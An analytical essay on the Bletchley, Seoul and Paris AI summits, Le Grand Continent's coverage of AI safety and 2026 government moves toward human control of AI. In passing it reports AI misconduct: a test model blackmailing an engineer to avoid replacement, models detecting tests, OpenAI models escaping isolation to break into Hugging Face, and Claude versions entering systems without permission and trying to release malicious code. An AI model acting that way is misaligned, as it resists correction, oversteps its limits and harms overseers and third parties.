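The strongest warning came at Bletchley, where governments declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. Some of those governments, though not China's, also agreed with leading AI companies that states should help test new models before release.

The most specific promises came in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, agreed to publish frameworks by the Paris summit explaining how they would recognise a severe risk and what they would do about it. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold they had set.

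| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories of the main declaration | 29 | 11 | 60 or 61, depending on the count |
| Severe risks | Warning of possible catastrophic harm | Ministers agreed to work on shared risk thresholds | Only risks to "information integrity" |
| Testing | Some governments and companies backed tests before release | Plan for a network of national safety institutes | Nothing new in the declaration |
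| Company commitments | Cooperation with government testing | Published safety frameworks | Declaration noted the earlier promises |

None of these promises was binding, and the companies set their own thresholds, so the summit did not abolish an effective system of control. But governments could have used the summit to compare the frameworks and ask for improvements. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that many of the companies had kept their promise but none presented its framework at the event. They showed new products instead.

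Caroli also pointed to the size of the Paris summit, which drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30. This made agreement harder but suited France, which wanted to attract investors. Size may explain why the Paris declaration was vague, but it doesn't explain why the declaration left out severe risks, since China, the United States and the European Union had all signed the Bletchley warning about them despite being rivals. Caroli counted 61 signatories in Paris, but the official list has 60.

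### The reception of the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley had also asked for a scientific review of AI risks, and the first full International AI Safety Report came out in late January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led more than a hundred contributors. They reviewed what general-purpose AI could do, how it might cause harm through misuse, malfunction or wider effects on society, and how well existing methods could limit the danger.

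In Paris, the report got most of its attention away from the main stage. CSIS described Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events, some of which dealt with loss of human control. The declaration included a paragraph on safety, which did not mention the report, and trust in AI was one of the summit's five themes. Caroli's view that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is therefore slightly too strong. Her description of it as "far from the center stage" is more accurate. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

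Many civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley were disappointed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign the declaration, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that the tone had changed but welcomed it. In the institute's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, he described the mood and recommendations of the earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding". Justin Vaïsse, director general of the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that promotes international cooperation, told GZERO Media (2025) that Europeans "certainly have a right to regulate".

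### Competition as the new priority

On the summit's last day, Mark Scott concluded in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that competition had become policymakers' "North Star". The article was published by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Scott noted that Donald Trump had cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and that Macron had promised to simplify European rules, saying "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world".

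Trump's return may explain Vance's speech and some of the European urgency, but it cannot explain the agenda. France chose the name "AI Action Summit" in 2024, before the American election, and wanted a summit about adoption and opportunity whoever won.

At CSIS, Caroli thought that Vance and Macron both wanted to play down rights and risks and emphasise opportunity and investment. In his speech on 10 February, Macron described a European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out fundamental rights and safety. Ursula von der Leyen also came to talk about growth, but Vance, who spoke just before her, did not stay to listen. The American and European leaders disagreed much more about whose companies and rules would prevail than about whether to speed up.

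*At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025), a commentary from the think tank RAND, was more hopeful about Europe and barely discussed safety. It described a strategy of "selective specialization", in which companies such as Mistral would concentrate on particular industries, European languages and compliance with European rules instead of only competing directly with the largest American companies. The commentary acknowledged that Europe had less than 10% of the market for designing and making semiconductors and that European AI funding was small compared with American funding.

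Some of its details were unreliable. It placed the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang at the summit, but Zhang Guoqing represented China. It also counted Intel's planned €30 billion chip factory in Magdeburg as a concrete step towards independence, although Intel had postponed the project in 2024 and would cancel it in July 2025. The specialisation argument does not depend on the factory, but the claim that Europe was already reducing its dependence is weaker without it.

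### What Le Grand Continent's contributors wrote about safety

Le Grand Continent's 10 February preview treated AI as a race and barely mentioned risk, which fits Scott's description of a contest over competitiveness. The publisher's policy paper on computing capacity from the same day also fits that description. Neither text is enough to show what the editors thought about the move away from safety.

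The review took the danger much more seriously in later articles. In May 2026, Storchan introduced and annotated an interview that Roman Yampolskiy had given to a British podcast. Yampolskiy argued that nobody had a reliable way to control a system more intelligent than people, and that such a system might destroy humanity through indifference rather than hatred. He said the simplest solution was not to build it. He wanted the United States and China to agree on this, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both countries, whichever built it.

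Storchan wrote in response to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws unknown to the software's developers. His introduction does not mention the Paris summit. It distinguishes *sûreté*, protecting people from a model's own dangerous behaviour, from *sécurité*, protecting models and infrastructure from attackers and misuse. The English term "AI safety" often covers both.

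A later note places Yampolskiy among the supporters of *sécurité* because he wants to prevent malicious use. This contradicts the interview, in which Yampolskiy says an AI agent could do harm without any malicious human. By Storchan's own definition, that is a problem of *sûreté*. The confusion may come from translation, since the French interview uses *sécurité* where an English speaker would probably have said "safety".

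In other notes, Storchan tested what Yampolskiy said. When the podcast hosts mentioned an experiment in which a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, Storchan explained that Anthropic had built a fictional scenario with few ethical ways out and that nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. When Yampolskiy stressed China's concern for safety, Storchan added that much Chinese regulation aimed to control content and that the Chinese army was pushing military AI. But he also supported part of the case for alarm by noting that safety tests can only establish a minimum level of risk, because some models detect that they are being tested.

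The review published more warnings that autumn:

- *Une intelligence surnaturelle est arrivée sur terre* (2026), from 8 September, reported the view of OpenAI's chief scientist that AI was about to escape its creators.
- Saillofest (2026), in *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA*, covered a leading Anthropic engineer who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming years above 10%.
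- *La bulle et le contrôle* (2026), a 42-minute read from 3 November, called AI "the new battlefield" under its headline.

The site's data lists Louis Puel for the first and third articles, but this is again poor evidence that he wrote them. The run of articles shows that the editors thought the warnings important, but not that they accepted the engineer's estimate or wanted development to slow.

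In an October article in Le Grand Continent, Jean-Noël Barrot explained why France had used its presidency of the Security Council to call the September meeting on AI. In July, OpenAI models had got around the protections isolating them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Versions of Claude had also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. OpenAI and Anthropic had both previously promised to make their models more secure. Barrot thought it would be naive to assume that the public knew about every incident.

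Barrot wrote that the OpenAI models had wanted to steal the answers to their exercise. But METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Barrot's broader point, that models had acted outside their developers' limits, holds either way. He did not connect the meeting with the summit France had hosted 19 months earlier.

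### American power and European dependence

The review's spring 2025 printed volume, *L'Empire de l'ombre. Guerre et terre au temps de l'IA* ("The Shadow Empire: war and land in the age of AI"), was mainly about political power. Giuliano da Empoli, a Swiss-Italian writer and former adviser to the Italian prime minister Matteo Renzi, wrote the introduction. Le Grand Continent's announcement, *Avant-première de l’Empire de l’ombre* (2025), listed four questions for the launch debate. The first was whether "techno-Caesarists" had already defeated "us", and the others concerned tyrannies, Vladimir Putin and a crisis of truth. The announcement does not mention the summit or discuss how to make AI systems safe, although the book went on sale only about two months after Vance's speech.

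Da Empoli told the Italian newspaper Il Foglio that it would be stupid to oppose AI, but that the central question was who held power over it and within what limits (Peduzzi, 2026, *L'AI è una grande partita di potere*). China had brought its technology entrepreneurs under Communist Party control to protect its political system. Da Empoli rejected China's methods and values but thought that Europe should be just as willing to defend liberal democracy, and that it could begin by enforcing its existing laws.

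On regulation, he disagreed with both Vance and much of what was said in Paris. He said companies' complaints about bureaucracy were rarely about EU rules and almost always about dealing with 27 national systems. That is plausible for a start-up hiring across borders, but companies also complain about laws such as the GDPR, which apply across the whole EU. His advice is compatible with part of what Macron promised, since governments could simplify some rules and enforce the rest.

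Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made Le Grand Continent's most direct argument about dependence in a September 2026 essay. It opens with the American export restrictions of 12 June, which suddenly cut Europeans off from Anthropic's most advanced models. European companies had already started to rely on these models. Washington later restored access, but Bradford saw the episode as further proof that the United States was not a reliable ally. She proposed a "third way" between accepting subordination and the illusion of complete technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to use and govern key technologies without depending on foreigners.

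The June restrictions are better evidence of dependence than anything announced in Paris. They show that an American government could cut off access and was willing to do so, but not how much Europe should pay to avoid a repeat. Bradford started from those restrictions, not from the summit. *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (Bradford, 2026), a separate article for a French foreign policy journal, also expressed concern about the power large AI companies were gaining over states.

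Bradford's "selective" sovereignty concerns how far Europe should depend on others for its technology, whereas RAND's similar-sounding "selective specialization" concerns which products European companies could sell successfully. RAND praised Mistral's partnerships with Microsoft, IBM and Google Cloud as a sophisticated way to use American infrastructure while keeping control of the core technology. A company in that position could keep its own models if Washington restricted Anthropic's, but would still be exposed if the restrictions extended to cloud services.

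The review's contributors did not all want the same degree of independence. In the same month as Bradford's essay, the review published the €620 billion Prométhée plan for a French AI laboratory. Bradford's third way could include such a laboratory, but she is much more cautious and warns that total sovereignty is an illusion. The two articles are good evidence that the review cared about European dependence, but not that its editors had agreed on a remedy.

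### Criticism of the review

The harshest criticism of the review is that it is too close to the people it writes about. In *Le Grand Continent, ou la géopolitique mondaine des petits Machiavel*, the French newsletter letempsdessalauds described the review's outlook as learned but spineless. It pointed to the review's annual meeting in the Italian Alps, which is under the patronage of the French and Italian presidents. Ministers attend, and the partners include the insurer Axa, the utility company Veolia and the missile maker MBDA. The newsletter also found da Empoli's introduction to *L'Empire de l'ombre* elegant but vague, with little to offer against Silicon Valley beyond humanism, European sovereignty and a way of life.

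Liberties' *Europe's New Court Intellectual* (2026) made a similar case against da Empoli without naming the review. The essay called him an "intellectual-for-hire" for Europe's political elites and noted that Macron had taken him to the United Nations General Assembly in 2024. It mainly criticized him for describing American and autocratic "predators" at length while leaving Europe's leaders largely unexamined.

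The AI articles support some of this. The review let Barrot, a serving minister, present his own initiative at length and repeated his word "irreversible" under the headline. However, it clearly identified him as the minister behind the initiative, so readers could allow for his interest.

The charge of vagueness fits the other articles less well. Bradford built her argument on a specific American decision, and Storchan's notes give readers reasons to doubt parts of what Yampolskiy said. In his Il Foglio interview, da Empoli answered part of the Liberties complaint by criticising Europeans for being afraid to use their own powers, but he said "we" and named no European leader who had failed to enforce the law.

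Il Foglio called da Empoli the review's director, but Gressani and Malik run it, and he described himself as "a sort of old uncle" to its young team. Criticism of his books therefore applies only partly to the review. The newsletter showed that the sponsors were present, but not that they had influenced any article.

Le Grand Continent's surviving preview of the summit repeated Macron's investment figure without examining it, but the article was short and early, which left little room for scrutiny. The preview is therefore not enough to show whether the review's closeness to the French government made it less critical of a summit that Macron hosted.

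### Governments return to the question of control

By late 2026, Macron had returned to AI safety, which the Paris summit had neglected. On 9 November he brought together about 50 people, in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported that the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

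The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), released that evening, committed participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) and managing their risks. It lists earlier work as its foundations, including the Seoul company commitments and the Security Council meeting, but leaves out France's own 2025 Paris summit, which had only noted the safety promises that France was now building on.

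Britain also wanted a wider agreement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after Macron's meeting that Britain hoped to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These aims are much closer to Bletchley's concerns than to the Paris agenda.

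In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, a briefing for Ifri, Pajot (2026) examined why the AI giants were suddenly calling for a pause and regulation together, and warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Vance had raised the same suspicion in Paris without naming a company that fitted it. By October 2026 several companies did, but the break-in at Hugging Face had happened regardless of who stood to gain from new rules. Independent evaluation would help with both regulatory capture and security incidents like this one, if the companies did not choose the evaluators or write the tests.
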